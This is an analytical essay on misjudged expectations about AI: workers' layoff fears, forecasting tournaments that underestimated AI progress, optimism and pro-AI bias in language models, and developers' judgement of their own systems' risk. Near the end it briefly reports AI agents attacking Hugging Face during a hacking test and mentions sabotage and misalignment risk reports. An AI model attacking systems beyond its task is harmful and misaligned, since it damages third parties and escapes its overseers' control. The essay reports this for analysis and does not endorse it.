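In the first case, all workers expect layoffs, but perhaps nobody expects to be laid off. In the second, all workers expect layoffs and 10% expect to be laid off. The average personal risk is 10% in both cases, and nobody is mistaken. Most people can be right to think that a misfortune will happen to somebody else, as with surveys about rare illnesses.

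The Boston Fed's 60% includes people who expected a shrinking industry as well as those who expected layoffs, and an industry can also shrink without laying anyone off. If 100 of its 1,000 workers retire and employers don't replace them, everybody should expect fewer workers and nobody needs to fear for their job. This seems to be roughly what is happening at some companies. People at 58 companies that use Claude, interviewed for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), described few layoffs but reduced hiring. A separate Anthropic study of the labour market found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, and tentative evidence that companies had slowed their hiring of younger people in exposed occupations. Those who lose most may be people who were never hired, and a survey that asks workers about their current job will miss them.

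### How many people have lost jobs to AI

So far, the workers who felt safe have mostly been right. Fortune (2026) reported that the American unemployment rate was 4.2% in June, and that an economist at Anthropic saw no significant effect of AI on the labour market. *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed Americans in July and August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 6% said they had got a job that hadn't existed before AI, and about 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement.

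Dixon's 3% can't show whether the Boston Fed's 10% were too worried, because it measures past job losses and they were worried about a future with no end date. Dixon also surveyed only people who had a job, so he missed anyone who had lost one and was still looking. If 60 in every 1,000 workers had lost a job to AI and half of them had found another, his method would count 30 among the 970 people with jobs, or 3%, when the true figure was 6%. Workers also can't always tell whether AI was the reason. An employer might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or cut jobs because of AI without saying so.

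### Whether nearer timelines change people's expectations

If people ignored credible warnings about their jobs, that would be better evidence of bias than the gap is. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how people respond to such warnings in an experiment with 2,440 American adults, described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). In March 2024, three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many occupations, from software engineers to nurses, in either 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were.

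*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) compared three warnings that gave different dates, the latest being 2060. According to its abstract, nearer dates generally did not make people more worried about job loss. With the groups combined, reading a warning raised worry about job loss, but only the 2060 warning had a significant effect on its own. The warnings did not change support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income, and they barely changed people's estimates of when job losses would happen.

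Ignoring the warning about 2026 could have been good judgement, although Menon and Zhang describe people's beliefs about automation as "stubborn". They suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable, but they did not test how credible each forecast seemed. Someone who read in March 2024 that AI would replace workers across the economy within two years has little reason now to regret not believing it. As in Sharot's belief-updating experiment, a test for wishful thinking would also need equally credible good news, such as a forecast that a person's occupation will grow.

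### Data that would settle the question

Researchers could compare workers' forecasts with what happens to them, as they can for everyday events such as arguments and gifts. They could ask a large sample of workers for the percentage chance that they will lose their job in the next year, and the chance that a typical colleague in the same job will. A year later, they could check payroll or unemployment records for everyone in the sample, including those who are out of work.

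Suppose workers put their own chance of losing their job to AI at 4% on average and a colleague's at 8%. If 8% of them lose their jobs this way, they were too optimistic about themselves. If 4% do, they were too pessimistic about their colleagues. The gap between the two estimates is the same in both cases, so we need to know how many workers lost their jobs to tell which one was wrong.

Such a study should count all job losses, because neither workers nor employers can reliably say which ones AI caused. The researchers could then compare occupations in which AI already does much of the work with similar ones in which it does little. They would also need far more people than most surveys include. If one worker in 100 loses their job to AI each year, a panel of 1,300, about the size the Boston Fed used, would include only about 13 such workers a year.

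## Forecasters who underestimated AI progress

Participants in forecasting tournaments give a probability and a date, so their answers can be scored, which is seldom possible with surveys of workers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and the rest were experts in those subjects. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

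The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports scores for the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off.

### Four AI results that came early

Three of the AI questions were about how well language models would do on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). Another was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

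| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the modern Brier scale, where 1 is the worst possible score, the superforecasters' olympiad forecast scores 0.95 and the experts' scores 0.84.

One such miss proves little, but four in the same direction look much worse. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four occurring. But all four depended on how quickly AI models improved, so a single wrong belief about that could have caused every miss, and it's probably fairer to count them as one large mistake. Even then, the four results together can't be more likely than the least likely of them, so the superforecasters' figures imply that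 the chance of all four was at most 2.3%.

These forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. Someone who makes that mistake may still be too optimistic or too pessimistic about whether AI will do good.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture

The same people overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes (superforecasters) or 0.60 million tonnes (experts) of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

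So forecasters don't seem to consistently expect too much or too little of new technology. One likely reason for the difference is that hydrogen and carbon capture require financing and building expensive plants, while a better language model can score higher on a test as soon as it is trained.

In all six cases, the specialists predicted more progress than the superforecasters. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may therefore have done better partly because specialists tend to be hopeful about their own field, and not only because they knew more, though two fields are too few to be sure.

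### Why simple rules did so well

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual was no more accurate than a simple rule that predicts no change or one that extends the recent trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute gives two reasons: many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and many others concerned quantities that change slowly, so the existing trend continued. Suppose ten questions each ask whether a rare disaster will occur within three years. The no-change rule answers 0% every time, and a careful forecaster answers 3%. If none of the disasters occurs, the rule gets a perfect score and the forecaster gets a slightly worse one, although 3% may have been a good estimate. If one does occur, the forecaster's average score is 0.095 and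 the rule's is 0.100, where lower is better.

An advantage of the trend rule is that it stops forecasters from relying on invented reasons for a trend to end. People can usually think of several, such as a shortage of money or data, but over two or three years most of them may not matter much. The rule still fails when a trend breaks, and it can't be applied to human extinction, for which there is no trend to extend.

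The median of everybody's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. It beat the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule.

Medians help because people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose the true value of something is 100, and five people guess 60, 80, 95, 125 and 140. On average they are off by 26, but the median guess is 95, which is off by only 5. Now suppose all five also share a belief that lowers their guesses by 50. The guesses become 10, 30, 45, 75 and 90, and the median is off by 55, which is slightly worse than the average individual's error of 50. A median removes errors that differ from person to person, and keeps those that people share. Most participants seem to have shared the belief that AI would improve slowly, so pooling their forecasts couldn't correct it. (More elaborate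 pooling methods belong with the question of how to adjust a forecast.)

### Two groups that could not persuade each other

In the tournament's best-known result, the experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

The organisers hoped that the experts, who knew the subject, and the superforecasters, who knew how to forecast, would learn from each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan, in which discussion and prizes should have led the two groups towards a common answer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views over the four months.

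Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when their forecasts can't be checked for decades. In support, they found that people who were most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

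That evidence is weaker than it looks. Someone who expects the danger to come from much more capable systems should be alarmed about 2100 but not about 2024. Overestimating how much other people worry is an error about people, not about AI. The superforecasters didn't change their minds either, and the same explanation could apply to them.

In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to find the source of the disagreement. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They searched for "cruxes", the questions answerable by 2030 that would change their estimates the most. Suppose a worried participant thinks some alarming event has a 25% chance of happening by 2030. She would raise her estimate from 20% to 35% if it happened and lower it to 15% if it didn't. Weighted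 by their probabilities, these two estimates average 20%. If they didn't, she should change her current estimate. The question is useful because either answer would change her estimate. If she would still say about 20% whatever happened by 2030, no near-term forecast could settle the disagreement.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. In a survey the same institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The tournament's participants were far more practised, but the difference between 3% and 0.38% is tiny by comparison.

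### Whether accurate forecasters see more danger

The people with the best short-run record didn't agree about the long run, so everybody else can't simply adopt their view. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-run questions despite this result. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and they were closely related, so a person's score is a rough measure of how well he or she understands AI, and a rough measure can hide real correlations. But the result rules out arguing that AI must be fairly safe because superforecasters are the best forecasters, or that their low estimate of extinction risk must be wrong because they were badly wrong about the olympiad.

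### What a larger panel expected

The institute has since started a survey, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), in which 339 experts from industry, universities and policy make forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, roughly four times the 2025 level, and to provide daily companionship for 15% of adults.

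In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040. They used forecaster Nate Silver's scale, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), level 8 a technology of the century (such as electricity), and level 9 a technology of the millennium (such as agriculture). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average ratings of people who answered both times.

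| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

An unbiased forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she expects to raise her estimate next year, she has a reason to raise it now. So if a group keeps revising upwards, its earlier estimates were probably too low. A single revision is only mild evidence of this, especially if it is small. Among the experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their ratings by more than one level, but 11% lowered theirs by as much.

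The superforecasters, who in 2022 had expected less from AI, changed their forecasts the most, and on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts. The median superforecaster gave 2047 as the date when most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and the median expert gave 2050. The term here means, roughly, AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work, at a comparable cost. Both dates assume that this happens before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. The experts' forecasts therefore imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%).

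Superforecasters were also the most hopeful about AI's consequences. About 70% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

### Forecasts of METR's time horizons

The panel also forecast AI models' time horizons, a measure from METR, the organisation that timed software developers working with and without AI. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with an 80% horizon of three hours succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person three hours. Its 50% horizon will be longer, because people can give it harder tasks if they accept failure half the time.

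The panel's forecasts were about the 80% horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026.

| Group | 80% horizon expected at the end of 2026 | Year it was expected to reach eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had already made most of the progress the experts expected for the whole year, with more than seven months left.

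METR's latest figures are for 50% success, so they can't be compared directly with these forecasts. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon has grown at that rate since May, it passed six hours around the end of August and eight hours in early October. The median expert's forecast for the eight-hour mark, made only five months earlier, would then have been wrong by more than three years. Even if the 80% horizon has grown half as fast, it will reach about 6.5 hours by the end of 2026, nearly double what the experts and superforecasters expected.

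A forecast about difficult programming problems proved too low even sooner. In late 2025, the panel predicted the best score any AI model would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

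A reader commenting on that article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, but not always the same one, and between them they had solved three. So the jump from one to five overstates how much AI as a whole improved. The forecast was still wrong, because it was about the best single model, and 14% of 15 problems is about two.

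### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. The panel's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026, mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

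The experts may have relied on the base rate. People had solved one of the seven problems in about 25 years, or 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of another solution is about 8% within two years, 18% within five and 46% within 15. The panel's first two figures are very close to these, as if AI would make little difference before 2030. A base rate is normally a good place to start, but this one came from a period when only humans were working on the problems.

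As with the olympiad, one miss proves little by itself. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter had put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster says the question hadn't felt harder than others, but its difficulty would depend on how accurate people turned out to be.

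The Riemann result is more informative alongside the olympiad, the coding test and the time horizon, because in all four cases AI went further or faster than the median forecaster expected. These results are related, and people who write about forecasts may pick the most surprising ones, so a fair estimate of the bias needs every AI question the panel has answered. But forecasters had already seen the tournament's misses when they made the later predictions, and they still underestimated progress.

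### When a share of the panel is not a probability

One widely quoted result from the panel was a misreading. The panel read three descriptions of AI in 2030, under slow, moderate and rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. In that scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days.

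Respondents predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. Critics objected that a predicted share of votes differs from a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Two experts could give the same answer while holding very different beliefs:

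- Anna is sure that progress will be moderate. She expects 23% of the panel to exaggerate and call it rapid, so she answers 23%.
- Boris thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. His average expectation is also 23%.

Anna thinks rapid progress has almost no chance and Boris thinks it has nearly a one-in-four chance, but the 23% figure doesn't distinguish between their views.

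One of the researchers defended the method, arguing that a question about the panel's future judgement lets the organisers reward accuracy even when no objective test exists, and that it uses the combined opinion of many people. Those are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't make the answer a probability. In December 2025, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid description.

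Critics also thought the "slow" description was too ambitious to be the lowest option. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. The researcher replied that people who expected less could still choose it as the best match. That's true, but putting such a future at the bottom of the scale may have made it seem unimpressive. The forecasts of test scores and time horizons avoid both problems because they have measurable answers.

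### Whether underestimating progress means underestimating danger

The panel's later answers suggest a link between speed and risk. In May and June 2026, its members estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. This is a lower bar than extinction, so the figures can't be compared directly with the tournament's 3% and 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates:

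| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Someone who accepts these figures, and who then learns that AI is improving faster than she thought, should raise her estimate of the danger. Suppose that progress can only be slow or rapid, and that she gives rapid progress a 20% chance. Her estimate for 2100 is

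0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

If she raises the chance of rapid progress to 60%, her estimate becomes 6.8%. But this corrects only her view of how fast AI will progress. The 2% and the 10% are guesses about events nobody has seen, and could be too high or too low.

Forecasters on both sides agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. If so, underestimating AI progress does little harm to forecasters beyond lowering their accuracy scores, and mainly harms people who rely on the forecasts and prepare too late.

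The two groups' forecasts were closer for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters doubted in 2022 that AI would kill everyone, but they don't seem to dismiss harm from AI in general.

### Economists and a different AI risk

Economists expect about as much progress as AI experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the average economist gave a 61% chance that AI in 2030 would best match a moderate or rapid scenario, and the average AI expert gave 62%. Yet the economists did not expect major departures from the usual economic trends.

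In September 2026, the Clark Center at the University of Chicago polled a panel of finance experts about the risk that investors had put too much money into AI (Clark Center Forum, *AI Risks*, 2026). Human extinction was also in the news at the time, because current and former Anthropic employees had said they took it seriously, but the poll wasn't about that risk and so isn't evidence of what economists think about it.

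The Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026) quotes some of the answers. Steve Kaplan thought the concentration of investment probably put the economy at risk, but that the expected benefits made the gamble very favourable. John Cochrane disagreed because he thought the biggest dangers are those that hit many industries at once, such as war. The answers also differed on chip companies that lend to their own customers. Darrell Duffie thought this lending made the system more fragile, while Jonathan Parker thought it kept the risk away from banks and pension funds.

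Investors could be too optimistic about AI even though forecasters have underestimated its progress. A model may do everything its makers promised and still earn little, for example because competitors offer the same thing cheaply.

### Language models as forecasters

People increasingly ask language models for forecasts, so it matters whether the models share these biases. Models may also soon be more accurate than the people in these tournaments. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a superforecaster benchmark on a test called ForecastBench by 2028. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

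Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many superforecasters thought the milestone would mean little. The human benchmark dates from 2024 and used different questions, many questions concern data such as weather and share prices, and new AI systems can try every two weeks. If 20 systems each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the point about repeated tries is correct.

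Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, set out to measure whether language models are optimists. They gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as a student taking an exam. Each model estimated the chance of success and, in a separate question, the chance of failure, both from 0 to 100. Cho and Koshiyama then calculated

skew = chance of success − (100 − chance of failure)

They called a model optimistic if its average skew was positive. Fourteen models were optimistic, with average skews from +4.2 (Gemini Pro 3.1) to +16.6 (GLM-4.7-flash). Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were pessimistic.

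However, the formula doesn't measure optimism. It is the same as adding the two answers together and subtracting 100, so swapping the answers makes no difference to the result. Suppose an exam has a pass rate of 50%:

| Model's chance of success | Model's chance of failure | Skew | What the answers show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0 | Far too hopeful |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | Far too gloomy |
| 60 | 50 | +10 | Inconsistent |
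| 50 | 60 | +10 | Inconsistent |

Cho and Koshiyama open with the example of a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its skew is −15, which counts as pessimistic even though the forecast sounds hopeful.

GPT-5.4-mini put the chance of success at 57% on average and the chance of failure at 56%, which the paper describes as joint inflation rather than directional optimism. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43% for success and 49% for failure. If we scale each pair to add up to 100%, the chances of success become about 51% and 47%, a much smaller difference than the models' skews of +13.1 and −7.7 suggest. Neither figure shows a bias unless we know how often the students and startups really succeed, and the scenarios are invented.

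The study does show that most models give two opposite outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. A manager who asks a model for the chance that a project will fail may therefore get a worse impression than one who asks for the chance that it will succeed. The inconsistency vanished when the scenario stated the true rate. It also depends on the training that follows a model's initial stage of learning from text. In Cho and Koshiyama's comparisons, this later training lowered the skew in all five pairs of Qwen models and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models.

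Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models favour AI as a field. They asked 11 models for advice on what to study, which career to choose, what business to start and where to invest. AI appeared in 75% of the lists of five recommendations, and was usually first when it did. The researchers don't call this a bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear.

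The researchers also compared the models' salary estimates with 2,004 American job records, matching AI jobs with similar ones outside AI. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the predicted salary by about 10%, although the AI jobs in the records paid only 2.7% more than their matches.

This comparison also has a problem, because the records list the "prevailing wage", an official standard for an occupation and area, and employers may pay more than that. If companies pay AI specialists well above the standard, the models' estimates could match real salaries and still appear too high.

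The final experiment avoids this difficulty because it used counts of degrees and other qualifications. The models estimated how many qualifications each of 608 programmes had awarded in a year, given facts such as the size of the institution and the previous year's number. They overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by about 28% more than those for similar programmes in other areas of computing, and all 11 models erred in this direction. This is good evidence that models overestimate AI in at least one respect.

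A model that overestimates the popularity of AI degrees could still underestimate AI's technical progress as much as the superforecasters did. It is trained on text written before its training ends, so its training data may leave out recent advances that its users know about. Researchers could test this by giving models the panel's questions before the answers are known and scoring the models and the panel in the same way.

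## AI developers judging the risk of their own systems

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also decide whether those systems are safe enough to train and release. If they underrate the danger, much of the harm will fall on people who had no say in the decision. Psychology research gives good reason to suspect that they do underrate it, but almost none of the evidence comes from studies of AI developers. Developers could also take too many risks without being biased.

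### The argument from psychology

Hardly anybody wants to destroy the world, so anyone who does destroy it will probably do so by mistake. Yudkowsky (2008) starts from this point in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* and reviews the mistakes psychologists have found people making about risk.

Experts are often too sure of themselves. In one study Yudkowsky cites, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have an even chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. He also mentions the Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's materials.

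People also judge a technology's risks by their general feeling about it. When experimenters told people about the benefits of nuclear power, those people judged its risks to be lower, though the information had no bearing on the risks. AI developers tend to expect enormous benefits. Yudkowsky says he once expected more good from AI than from any other technology, and felt no anxiety about it until he worked through the problems in detail.

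A third mistake is to overestimate the chance that several things will all go right. If a safety plan has seven steps that must all work, and each has a 90% chance of working, the plan has only a 48% chance of succeeding.

A list drafted by an AI safety researcher in 2018 adds biases that could particularly affect development teams. A team might overrate its control over a system, grow fond of the system from seeing it every day, or stick with an unsafe design because it has already spent years on it. It might also think its own system is safer than other companies'. The table shows the source of the evidence for each step.

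| Step in the argument | Who took part in the studies |
|---|---|
| Experts are too sure of their estimates | Engineers, doctors and others |
| Expecting benefits makes a risk seem smaller | The public and financial analysts (and Yudkowsky's memory of himself) |
| Teams persist with failing designs | Managers and software teams |
| Familiarity makes people like things more | Mostly volunteers in psychology experiments |
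| People think misfortunes are likelier to happen to others | Mostly students and patients, with disputed results |

Of the groups studied, the software teams are the most similar to AI developers, but a late software project is very different from a dangerous one. Yudkowsky conceded in 2008 that there were no experiments on how people think about existential risks. It is reasonable to guess that the other findings apply to AI companies, but the details could be wrong. For example, Moore and Healy found that people overestimate their own performance on hard tasks but rank themselves below others. Making powerful AI safe is hard, so developers might overestimate how well they will do it without thinking they are better at it than their rivals.

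Yudkowsky also warns that learning about biases can make people worse at reasoning, because it gives them a new excuse to dismiss people they disagree with. He advises showing that someone has the facts wrong before explaining why they made the mistake. People who have spent their careers warning about AI also have a stake in how its risk is judged. Yudkowsky once gave a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, an estimate he later called "complete gibberish".

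### Whether a company overrates its own care

Anthropic openly justifies building AI by pointing to the care it takes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company was founded on the reasoning that the total risk from AI would be lower if Anthropic built it carefully than if the company didn't exist.

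He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

This would be overplacement if Anthropic ranked itself higher than it deserves. Some company has to be the most careful, and it may be Anthropic. If the staff of five companies all said that theirs was the most careful, at least four of them would be wrong, but we wouldn't know which. They might also mean different things by "careful", as drivers do. One company could be proud of its published research and another of how securely it contains its models.

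Even a company that correctly ranks itself as the most careful could be wrong about its effect on the world. Suppose the risk of catastrophe from the AI industry would be 10% without Anthropic. Anthropic's good example lowers the risk by one percentage point, but the extra competition raises it by two because everyone hurries. The risk is then 11%, even though Anthropic is the most careful company. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the related point in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough.

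Amodei acknowledges that a leading AI company has more influence on its competitors but also speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy overall. He may be right, but he is judging his own company by comparison with a world without it, which nobody can observe. His story about job candidates is some evidence that other companies copy Anthropic's practices, but it is no evidence of how much Anthropic has accelerated them.

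Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doesn't always flatter his own company. In July 2026, AI agents from its competitor OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to see this as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

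### The unilateralist's curse

A group can take too many risks even if nobody in it is biased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one of several parties can do something that affects everybody. In one example, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them want to keep it secret, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

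Suppose a harmful action has a true value of −1, and five parties each estimate that value. Their estimates are right on average, with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A party acts if its own estimate is above zero.

- One party acts only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which has a probability of 16%.
- The probability that it doesn't act is 84%, so the probability that none of the five acts is 0.84⁵, or 42%.
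- The probability that at least one acts is therefore 58%.

In general, if each of N parties has a probability p of acting, the probability that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With ten parties it would be 82%. The party with the most optimistic estimate determines what happens, and that estimate tends to be more optimistic when there are more parties.

The parties that act in this example think, on average, that the action is worth about +0.5, which is too optimistic by 1.5, even though every party used an unbiased method. We would expect the same of AI companies, because people who thought AI was too dangerous to build mostly didn't found one. If a survey showed that developers are more optimistic than other experts, we couldn't tell from it whether wishful thinking or this kind of selection was responsible.

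Bostrom and colleagues propose that parties in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share evidence, vote, or require a higher estimate before acting. If the five parties acted only on estimates above 1, the probability of the harmful action would fall from 58% to 11%. If the action's true value were +1, they would still take it in 97% of cases.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people use the idea to stop others from acting, when acting alone usually does good. The numbers partly support this. A single party would wrongly reject an action worth +1 in 16% of cases, while five parties would almost never all reject it. If every action is worth either +1 or −1, having five parties free to act is better than having one when more than about 73% of the actions are good. Inventions may well meet this condition. But the argument is much weaker when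 the potential harm is irreversible and far larger than the benefit.

Unlike the five parties in the model, AI companies read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors are probably similar, and five companies with identical errors would be no more likely to act than one. The model also assumes that it doesn't matter who acts, but Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that it matters a great deal. If he is right, Anthropic may do some good by building a system that others would have built anyway, but a company that is wrong about this could make the same argument.

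### A race between careful teams

Companies also compete, which can make them cut precautions even when they know exactly how dangerous this is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has some level of ability, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
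2. Its score is its ability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
3. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works well. Otherwise there is a disaster.
4. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With an e of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

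If there are n teams and none of them knows anybody's ability, including its own, the probability of disaster is

1 − μ/(e × n)

or zero if μ is at least as large as e × n. More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely. A larger μ makes it less likely, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The table gives the results when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
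|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These percentages depend on invented inputs, so they aren't estimates of the real danger, but they show that accurate beliefs don't prevent a dangerous race. The race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners.

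In Johnson and Fowler's contests, overconfident people win prizes from accurate ones, which is a reason to expect overconfident companies in such a race. Overplacement could also make the race more dangerous. A company that believes only it can be trusted with powerful AI will see a rival's success as nearly as bad as a disaster, which means a high e. If all five teams come to believe this about themselves, and e rises from 0.5 to 1, the probability of disaster in the first column of results rises from 60% to 80%.

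In the model, greater safety always means slower development. Amodei disputes this because he thinks responsible practices attract good staff and customers. If they do, companies have a commercial reason to be careful, which is missing from the model. But he accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom.

### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic has published assessments of the danger from its own models, so outsiders can check its reasoning. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk that models acting on their own would contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had raised the rating for misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, from very low to low. The two reports cover different models,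 so the earlier rating may have been right at the time.

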